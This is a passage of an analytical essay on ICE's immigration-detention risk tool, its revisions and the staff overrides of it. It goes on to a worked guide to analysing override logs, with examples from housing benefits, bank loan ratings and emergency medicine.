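For most people ICE wasn't legally required to detain, the first version recommended release only if both ratings were low. If either was high, it recommended detention with the option of bond. It referred everyone else to a supervisor without recommending an outcome.

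The officer records whether she agrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who overrides the tool must type a reason, so this is a write-over design. People in discretionary detention can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but the hearing isn't automatic and may take weeks to arrange.

Suppose police stop Luis for driving without a licence, and he has one other recent traffic conviction. Each offence adds 2 points, for a public-safety score of 4. He has valid identification and has lived for years at the same address with his American wife, which gives him a flight-risk score of −5. Both ratings are low in 2013, so the tool recommends release. Later versions would treat him differently:

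| Version | Main changes | Result for Luis | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Lower cut-offs for medium and high danger, and more weight on criminal records | No recommendation to release, because 4 points is now medium | Fewer overrides and a closer match with ICE's priorities and decisions |
| February 2015 | Recent entry replaces most signs of flight risk, and bond recommendations end | Probably release if he entered before 2014 | New enforcement priorities |
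| June 2017 | Release recommendations end, and referrals to supervisors fall | Detention or referral | An executive order against "catch and release" |

### How often staff disagreed, and in which direction

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They measured "dissent", which includes officers' written objections as well as supervisors' overrides. Their rates may be higher than the true override rate because a supervisor can reject an officer's objection.

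Staff dissented much more often when the tool rated someone a low danger. In a version used from 2012, they dissented in 32.6 percent of low-danger cases and 17.8 percent of high-danger ones. In the version used before the 2016 election, the rates were 20.3 and 1.7 percent. (A caption in the paper pairs these figures differently, but the gap widens either way.)

These rates alone don't prove that staff wanted more detention. Someone with a low danger rating could have a high flight risk and a recommendation to detain, so an officer who dissented might have wanted to release him. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, shows that overrides before June 2017 favored detention. Officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain.

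Dissent also changed while the scoring rules stayed the same. It fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election, then rose from about 4 to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo accept that the fall may reflect staff getting used to a new system. They attribute the rise partly to politics, since the officers' union opposed the Obama administration's immigration policies.

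In September 2016, the union endorsed Donald Trump. Staff dissented from 26 percent of low-danger ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but from 43.5 percent and 53.1 percent on the first and second days after the announcement. The endorsement may have encouraged them, but those two days probably included only a few hundred low-danger cases. The paper's statistical model of the same six weeks gives an average dissent rate of 7.4 percent for these ratings, not 26 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

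Koulish and Calvo call the part of the gap that their model can't explain "punitive bias". That label is too strong, because the unexplained part could also include facts about the person that officers knew but the data omitted. However, those facts would have to change quickly to explain a sharp rise in dissent while the formula stayed the same.

### Did ICE fit the tool to its overriders?

The best evidence that overrides influenced the tool's scoring is a January 2014 memo from ICE headquarters. In it, headquarters told field offices that new scoring would bring the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were making. This was intended to produce a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new scoring put more emphasis on criminal records, so that fewer people would receive a low danger rating.

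Staff overrides were a poor guide to the tool's accuracy. Supervisors were instructed in training materials to override recommendations that conflicted with their local office's policy on detention and bond. Such an override, like many that federal probation officers make for sex offenders, follows a standing rule and is not evidence that the person was likely to abscond or hurt someone.

Evans and Koulish asked the government for the evidence behind its choice of risk factors and its later changes to the tool. They received nothing that explained the source of the tool's risk logic. ICE may have had such evidence, but if it had tested its changes against missed hearings or new arrests, it would have had a good reason to release the results.

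The 2014 revision raised the severity assigned to domestic violence and most drug possession, but lowered it for petty theft and illegal re-entry. Its effect on overrides is unclear, because dissent had already halved before the revision. ICE also narrowed the range of people for whom the tool recommended release or bond and left more decisions to supervisors, which can reduce overrides without improving the tool's recommendations.

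A guide to the new scoring tied the February 2015 changes to President Obama's announcement in November 2014 that immigration enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. The timing and contents of the revision fit those priorities as well as they fit Koulish and Calvo's view that it was another concession to officers who favoured detention. The revision also made the tool more lenient in one respect, by removing minor traffic offences such as Luis's from the danger assessment.

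The claim that overrides led ICE to change its risk tool in June 2017 rests on timing. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) examined records from ICE's New York City field office, obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union. Supervisors' override rate for people rated a low danger rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. ICE removed the tool's release recommendation in June, and overrides quickly fell.

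Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides helped drive the change. But President Trump had issued his executive order in January, and in February the Secretary of Homeland Security had told officers to enforce the law against all immigration violators, whatever their risk. Those instructions could have caused both the overrides and the new version of the tool. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department said it had changed the tool to match the order and didn't mention overrides.

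Koulish and Calvo claim more broadly in their published abstract that larger gaps in dissent led to harsher scoring later. ICE used 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016, but they group these into three periods separated by two major revisions, which are too few to establish a general pattern. The memo is good evidence that ICE adjusted the tool in 2014 to match the decisions of officers who overrode it, but a change of policy explains the 2015 and 2017 changes at least as well.

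### What happened to releases

The New York records show how recommendations and decisions changed for about 20,400 people whom the law didn't require ICE to detain:

| Year | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended bond | Tool referred to supervisor | ICE released | ICE set bond | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% | 26% | 23% | 19% | 22% | 60% |
| 2014 | 7% | 15% | 25% | 26% | 14% | 60% |
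| 2015 | 4% | 1% | 20% | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| 2016 | 5% | 0% | 22% | 5% | 0% | 94% |
| 2017 | 5% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 97% |
| 2018 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| 2019 (to mid-July) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The largest shift came in 2015, under Obama. Supervisors could still set bond after the tool stopped recommending it, but they did so for only one person in 2016, compared with 559 in 2014.

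The table also suggests that staff did not always want more detention. In 2014, the tool recommended release for 292 people in New York, but ICE released 1,025. The tool had probably referred many of the others to supervisors without making a recommendation. In 2016, it recommended release for 83 people and ICE released 84, although the tool still referred more than a fifth of cases. Supervisors therefore seem to have become much stricter even when the tool made no recommendation. The new enforcement priorities may explain this, or the tool may have been referring different kinds of people.

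Yearly totals mix the tool's effect with the effects of changes in policy and in whom ICE arrested. Hausman therefore compared decisions just before and just after ICE changed the tool on 5 June 2017. Releases, with or without bond, fell suddenly from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The drop should be due to the new version if nothing else affecting releases changed abruptly that day.

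Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now made that recommendation in more than 90% of cases. When officers chose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman suggests that ICE officers, who answer to superiors, may have less freedom to disagree than judges do.

Hausman's estimate covers all the changes ICE made on the same day, including altered flight-risk scores and a two-thirds cut in referrals to supervisors. He couldn't measure how much each change contributed. But the drop in releases is strong evidence that the tool influenced decisions, because releases would not have halved if the new version had only reproduced what staff were already doing.

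Some press accounts claimed a much larger effect. Above the Law's *ICE’s Bond Algorithm Has One Response* (2018) cites a Reuters report that the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE detained tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. Techdirt's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool To Make Sure It Can Always Keep* blames the software for a tripling of detentions. But the new version of the tool was in use for less than seven months of 2017, and ICE was also arresting more people who posed little risk.

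### When an override records a policy

When an agency revises a tool to match its users' decisions, it can spread the preferences of users who override the tool to users who follow it. In an invented example, a tool recommends release for 200 of 1,000 people and detention for the other 800. Officers override 120 of the release recommendations and 20 of the detention recommendations. The agency then revises the tool to recommend detention for everyone.

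| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to release | 200 | 0 |
| Overrides toward detention | 120 | 0 |
| Overrides toward release | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 14% | 5% |
| People released | 100 | 50 |

The override rate falls by almost two-thirds, but at least 30 of the 80 people whom officers had released without objection on the tool's advice would now stay in detention. The agency has also learned nothing about whether the 120 people whom other officers refused to release were dangerous. Training a model on overrides carries the same risk.

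Changing a tool to match a new policy can be legitimate. An administration may lawfully want stricter enforcement, and a tool that reflects the old policy will produce overrides until someone updates it. However, the rules on discretionary detention require a case-by-case judgement of danger and flight risk. Evans and Koulish argue that a tool based on enforcement priorities can't justify civil detention, and that calling its output "risk" hides the change from the supervisors who review it. Even someone who rejects their legal argument could agree with Hausman that such a change should be public. ICE changed the tool in June 2017, and the press reported it a year later.

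### The tool since 2018

After the change, the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, so reports that it could only recommend detention were slightly wrong. ICE said in 2018 that the tool could also make recommendations about bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The New York records contain no bond recommendations from 2016 to mid-2019, so the bond option either had no practical effect there or existed only elsewhere.

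ICE was still using the tool in the 2023 fiscal year, which ended that September. According to HSToday's summary of an audit by Homeland Security's inspector general, over two fiscal years ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3.5 percent. Most of those released had a high flight-risk rating, and 328 had a high danger rating. ICE's records lacked an adequate explanation of the decision for 190 of the 266 releases sampled.

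That sample covered only overrides toward release. If nobody asks the same questions about low-risk people whom ICE detains, officers have one more reason to choose detention. It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool in 2026 or whether it ever restored the release recommendation.

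## How to analyse an override log: a worked example

ICE changed its risk tool partly to reduce overrides, apparently without first checking whether the officers who overrode it were right. To check that, an agency needs a detailed log and must look beyond the overall override rate.

### What to record

| Field | What analysts can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the tool saw them | Find a blank or wrong input that someone has since corrected |
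| Tool version | Link a change in overrides to an update |
| Score | See whether cases cluster beside a threshold |
| Recommendation | Count overrides at all |
| Final decision | Know what the person chose instead |
| User | Tell one officer's habit from a pattern across the staff |
| Time | Match a change to an event, or notice five edits in three minutes |
| Reason | Tell a missing fact from a standing rule or a lack of time |
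| Later outcome | Tell corrective overrides from harmful ones |

Official requirements cover only some of these fields. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical-record software. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must be able to export at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user, the date and the location. A hospital with only those fields could see that doctors dismissed an alert 500 times in March, but not that the laboratory result behind the alert was blank or that someone had updated the rule in February. ONC has since narrowed the wider rule, with effect from 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC dropped some requirements on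 documenting tools and managing their risks.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed system for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, has a stricter list. It treats a log as deficient if it lacks the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator or any risk flags, or if nobody can link an entry to a version of the system. This is an interpretation of the Act, which doesn't list all of these fields for most systems.

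Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for each automated decision system, and some of its questions are about audit trails. Employment and Social Development Canada completed it for a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department answered that it logs overrides and which version of the system was used for each decision. But the audit trail doesn't identify authorised decision-makers, and users can't give feedback through the system. The department could therefore notice a rise in overrides after an update, but would have trouble finding out why staff had made them.

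Another field is useful when a system drafts text as well as proposing a decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, includes a flag for whether the person kept the underlying decision. The flag distinguishes an official who accepts a refusal but softens the wording of the letter from one who disagrees and changes the refusal to an approval. Without the flag, both changes would look like the same kind of edit.

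### One missing field in 10,000 cases

Suppose a housing agency uses a tool to recommend whether to approve or refuse claims for help with rent. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 60 or more. Officers have been overriding 10 percent of its recommendations. In the month after a software update, they override 1,200 of 10,000, or 12 percent.

A manager might put a rise of two percentage points down to a difficult month. An analyst who compares claims with and without each input finds something more alarming:

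| Claims | Recommendations | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent missing | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Monthly rent present | 9,600 | 960 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |

The update has stopped the tool from importing the rent for 400 claims. The software treats a blank as zero, so the tool calculates that these people need no help and recommends refusing them all. Officers can still see the rent in the tenancy agreement.

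At the old rate, the analyst would expect 400 × 0.1 = 40 overrides among these claims. If officers decide each case independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves such a count, is

√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.

The actual count of 240 is more than 33 standard deviations above 40. Officers' decisions are not fully independent, since colleagues share habits and one officer may handle many similar claims, so the true standard deviation may be larger. But even if it were 30, chance would be a very poor explanation.

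The overall rise is also too large to be chance. At the old rate, 10,000 recommendations would produce 1,000 overrides on average, with a standard deviation of 30. But the manager cannot tell from the total where to look, and would not have noticed a smaller fault in it. If the update had affected only 40 claims and officers had overridden 24 of them, the overall rate would have risen from 10 to 10.2 percent.

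The analyst could find the fault only because the log kept the inputs as the tool received them. If officers had typed in the missing rents and the system had overwritten the blanks, all 10,000 claims would look complete.

### Reviewing the accepted cases

The obvious next step is to review the 240 overrides. Suppose reviewers check each file against the tenancy agreement and the benefit rules, and find that 225 overrides were corrective and 15 were harmful. (Some people with a missing rent had too much in savings to qualify anyway.) The agency also has to review the 160 refusals that officers accepted, because the overrides alone are compatible with very different results:

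| Wrong recommendations among the 160 accepted | Wrong recommendations among all 400 | Share of wrong ones that officers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 (56%) | 100% |
| 95 | 320 (80%) | 70% |
| 160 | 385 (96%) | 58% |

If the reviewers find 95 missed mistakes, the agency owes money to 95 households it would not have found by reading overrides. That would also mean officers miss about three in ten of these mistakes, even when the correct figure is in the file. If the agency had looked only at the 240 overrides, it might have praised the staff for catching the fault and investigated no further.

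Claims with complete data can contain errors too, but the 8,640 accepted ones are too many to check in full. The agency could check a random sample of 200. If four of those recommendations were wrong, its best estimate would be that about 170 of the 8,640 are wrong, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70 to 430. Employment and Social Development Canada describes a similar precaution for its benefits model. Officers spot-check a random selection of the claims for which the model predicts no change, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

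A sample of the 960 ordinary overrides completes the picture. Suppose 80 of 200 prove corrective, or 40 percent. Applied to all 960, that share gives these totals:

| Claims | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Errors removed by overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent missing | 225 | 15 | 210 |
| Rent present | 384 (estimated) | 576 (estimated) | −192 |
| All | 609 | 591 | 18 |

Officers are correcting errors from a broken import for hundreds of households, but they are also adding errors to claims that the tool handles properly, so the overrides seem to make almost no difference overall. A ban on overrides would prevent the added errors but leave the import errors uncorrected. The agency therefore needs to find out why officers override the tool in ordinary cases.

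### Separating faults of the tool, the staff and the rules

The analyst now sorts the 960 by officer. One of them, Reed, has overridden 22 percent of her recommendations, while her colleagues have overridden just under 10 percent of theirs. She looks like the problem until the analyst also separates claims by the applicant's type of work:

| | Self-employed applicants | Other applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
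| Reed | 50 of 200 (25%) | 3 of 40 (8%) | 53 of 240 (22%) |
| Her colleagues | 350 of 1,400 (25%) | 557 of 7,960 (7%) | 907 of 9,360 (10%) |

Reed handles mostly self-employed applicants, and every officer overrides often on those claims. Assigning claims at random would make the officers easier to compare, which is why the near-random assignment of bail judges was useful to researchers.

Most of the overrides for self-employed people carry the same reason code, "income varies". This shows where to look but doesn't settle who is at fault. Reviewers have to compare a sample of files with the tool's formula and with the benefit rules, and they could find any of these:

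| What reviewers find | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rules call for a yearly average, but the tool uses last month's income | Tool | Correct the formula |
| The tool already uses a yearly average, and officers adjust for it again | Staff | Show officers what the score includes |
| The rules require last month's income, which misstates what these people live on | Rule | Ask the legislature or ministry to change the rule |

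If the third explanation is correct, the officers' overrides may be humane but unlawful. Retraining the officers would lead to fewer overrides in the log without helping anyone, and changing the tool to match their decisions would make its output break the rules too.

Splitting the log by office can show local instructions. If one office overrides three times as often as the others and its officers mostly choose the same option, they may be following a manager's policy, as ICE supervisors were trained to do. Splitting it by race, sex or age can show unequal treatment, but the analyst has to compare people with similar inputs and check that those inputs were correct, because scoring errors explained most of one apparent racial gap in Allegheny County.

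The more ways an analyst splits a log, the more false alarms she will get. If she tests 100 groups in which nothing is wrong, about five will cross the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Small groups are especially misleading. At a 10 percent override rate, an officer with 20 cases would average two overrides, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so four overrides mean very little even though that is double the expected number. The analyst can treat the first month's patterns as suspicions and test them on the next month's cases.

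### Finding write-arounds

This analysis depends on officers recording their disagreement. If they change the inputs instead, the evidence is in earlier versions of the form, which many systems don't keep.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that rated each applicant for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could edit the application and request a new rating. They earned a bonus for the volume of loans they made and lost nothing if a customer later defaulted. The bank's official systems stored only the last rating, but a little-used risk-management system, which most loan officers didn't know about, stored every rating.

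Across 242,011 applications, officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings each. They tried hardest when an application had narrowly failed, and when the bank tightened its cut-off in January 2009, the extra attempts moved with it:

| Period | Worst rating that passed | Average attempts when the first rating just passed | Average attempts when it just failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
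| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted €4,000 and had debts of €23,000. The application failed with a rating of 12. The officer raised the entered monthly income by €50 and cut the entered debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put them back to €10,000 and made the loan. The official record shows an ordinary application with a rating of 11.

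Repeated edits can also be honest, because people mistype figures. Berg and colleagues therefore compared how often the loans defaulted. Among loans from the first period that only just passed, 12.2 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1 percent of those with one or two. The difference was only half a percentage point for loans two ratings further from the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out.

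This is strong evidence that the edits made the ratings less accurate, though some officers may not have invented anything. An officer who rechecks only failed applications, and stops rechecking each one once it passes, will correct the mistakes that count against her customers and leave those that favour them. Her ratings will then be too good even if every correction is true. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) still describe the behaviour as widespread manipulation in the peer-reviewed version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*.

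An agency that has kept only the final scores can look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. At the invented housing agency, which approves claims from 60 points, the counts might look like this:

| Score | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the scores on either side | 104 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Actual | 101 | 88 | 55 | 149 | 104 | 97 |

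There are 62 fewer claims than expected below the threshold and 62 more than expected at or above it, so officers may have moved about 60 claims up across the threshold.

Bunching can have innocent causes. If the form awards points in steps of 10, for example, many people will score exactly 60 without anyone changing an answer to get them there. The agency can check whether the cluster existed before 60 became the threshold, or whether it moves when the threshold does, as the loan officers' extra attempts did. A smooth set of scores doesn't rule out write-arounds, because changing an answer worth 20 points may push a claim well above the threshold.

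### Testing whether staff know something the tool doesn't

Reviewers can check the housing claims against documents. In many other settings, no document contains the right answer, but the log may still show whether people's decisions draw on useful information that the tool lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) developed a test for this and tried it on emergency-room doctors.

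Let X be the inputs the tool has, Y the outcome, and Ŷ (pronounced "Y-hat") the person's decision, treated as a prediction of Y. The person may also know facts U that the tool lacks. If those facts contribute nothing useful, then among people with the same X, the decision should be unrelated to the outcome. In symbols, the hypothesis to test is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". If the data contradict H₀, the person's decisions contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from X alone, however sophisticated it was.

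The test swaps decisions between patients with identical inputs. Suppose Ann and Beth are two such patients, and the doctor admits Ann and sends Beth home. Ann later needs an urgent procedure and Beth recovers without one, so both decisions were right. If the doctor had no information beyond the inputs, she was just as likely to admit Beth and send Ann home. The analyst pairs up many patients like these, swaps the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, and counts the errors. The analyst repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, luck is an unlikely explanation for the doctor's accuracy.

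Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors. Doctors had made the better choice in 42 of those pairs. Chance alone would give about 22, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the doctors evidently noticed something that the score omits. They might, for example, have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding more dangerous.

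The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than a rule based on the score. They admitted 86 percent of the patients, and 55 percent of their decisions were right by the study's definition. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time. It would still have admitted 98 percent of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. Both findings can be true because a person can have valuable private information and use the recorded facts badly. An agency that compared only accuracy would conclude that it should remove the doctors, and would lose their private information.

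The result doesn't show how much that information is worth. Only 44 pairs in 1,000 were informative, partly because doctors admitted nearly everyone. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful here. An urgent procedure counted as a bad outcome, and a patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get one than an identical patient at home. A separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients were readmitted within 30 days. These two features of the data reduce this problem and the related one of selective labels, but neither removes it entirely.

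The housing agency could use the test more safely, because an officer's decision can't change whether someone was entitled to help. Among the 400 claims with no rent, the test would almost certainly show that officers had information the tool lacked. They knew the rent, so the remedy would be to repair the import. The test can detect useful private information, but an agency can't tell from it whether the tool has a temporary fault or the officers have a skill that nobody could write into a formula. The test also needs many people with the same or nearly the same inputs, who are hard to find when a tool uses hundreds of inputs.

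### Training a model on overrides

A more ambitious use of the log is to train the tool on it. Singh and colleagues propose this in *Learning from Disagreement*, which grew out of their work for Altitude on a live clinical system. They compare an override to the feedback used to train chatbots, in which people pick the better of two answers. A doctor who rejects recommendation r and chooses a′ expresses a similar preference, with the advantage that she is an expert and her choice can be checked against the patient's later health.

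Singh and colleagues don't want a model to learn the same lesson from every override. They distinguish five types:

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he isn't taking his pills, which the record omits | The facts the model receives |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same facts and disagrees | The model's view of the best treatment |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time today | Nothing |
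| Protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse has never started this drug and refers the patient elsewhere | The support the nurse receives |

Sorting overrides this way is useful even if nobody trains a model on the log, because each kind calls for a different repair. But staff rarely label their overrides by kind, so the system would have to infer the kind from their past behaviour, their colleagues' choices and any reasons they gave.

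The capability type matters most to the argument. Suppose an effective heart drug is the right recommendation, but 35 of 50 clinicians override it because they lack the confidence to prescribe it. A model that counted every response equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their solution is to estimate each clinician's capability, κ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to give her preferences a weight of

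β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

The probability that she prefers a′ to r is then

P(a′ ≻ r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)]),

where R is the true value of each treatment for that patient under the clinic's payment arrangements, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A highly capable clinician will nearly always prefer the better treatment, while a less capable one's choices are closer to random.

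Whether this prevents suppression bias depends on the weights. As a simplification, we can treat each response as a weighted vote, with a κ of 0.2 for each of the 35 overriders and 0.9 for each of the 15 others. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the overriders' votes total 10.5 and the others' total 15, so the model keeps recommending the drug. If β₀ is 2 instead, the totals are 77 and 43.5, and the model stops recommending it. Someone has to choose or estimate these numbers, and an error can bring back the suppression bias that the weights were meant to prevent.

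The larger difficulty is that the system would treat clinicians as less capable when the current model predicts their choices poorly. A clinician with good private information is also hard to predict, because she acts on facts the model lacks, and those facts are what make her judgment valuable. At the housing agency, where the model's input was a rent of zero, the system would rate the officers who overrode the 240 refusals as unreliable and those who accepted every refusal as excellent. It would therefore give the least weight to the officers who had noticed the fault.

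Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and would test the trained model against patients' outcomes, rejecting it if the treatments it favoured were associated with worse results. This safeguard is sensible, but it brings back the problem of missing outcomes, and patients whose doctors overrode the model may have been sicker to begin with. Singh and colleagues say their method therefore needs careful causal analysis, which they don't develop.

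They also warn that once a model stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so if the model was wrong to stop, the log contains nothing that would correct it. And if the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the weights will amplify it. ICE's 2014 revision posed a cruder form of the same danger.

The proposal therefore has to assume that the person who overrides is free to choose, that she is trying to benefit the patient rather than avoid blame or extra work, and that her disagreement with the model is a fair guide to her skill. Singh and colleagues argue that paying for good results rather than per visit would help with motives, but they have not yet reported a test of the method. Until someone does, an agency could use overrides to select cases for expert review, add a random sample of cases in which the model's recommendation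 was accepted, and train its model on the experts' findings. This would be slower and produce far fewer examples, but the agency would not have to infer which users' overrides are reliable.
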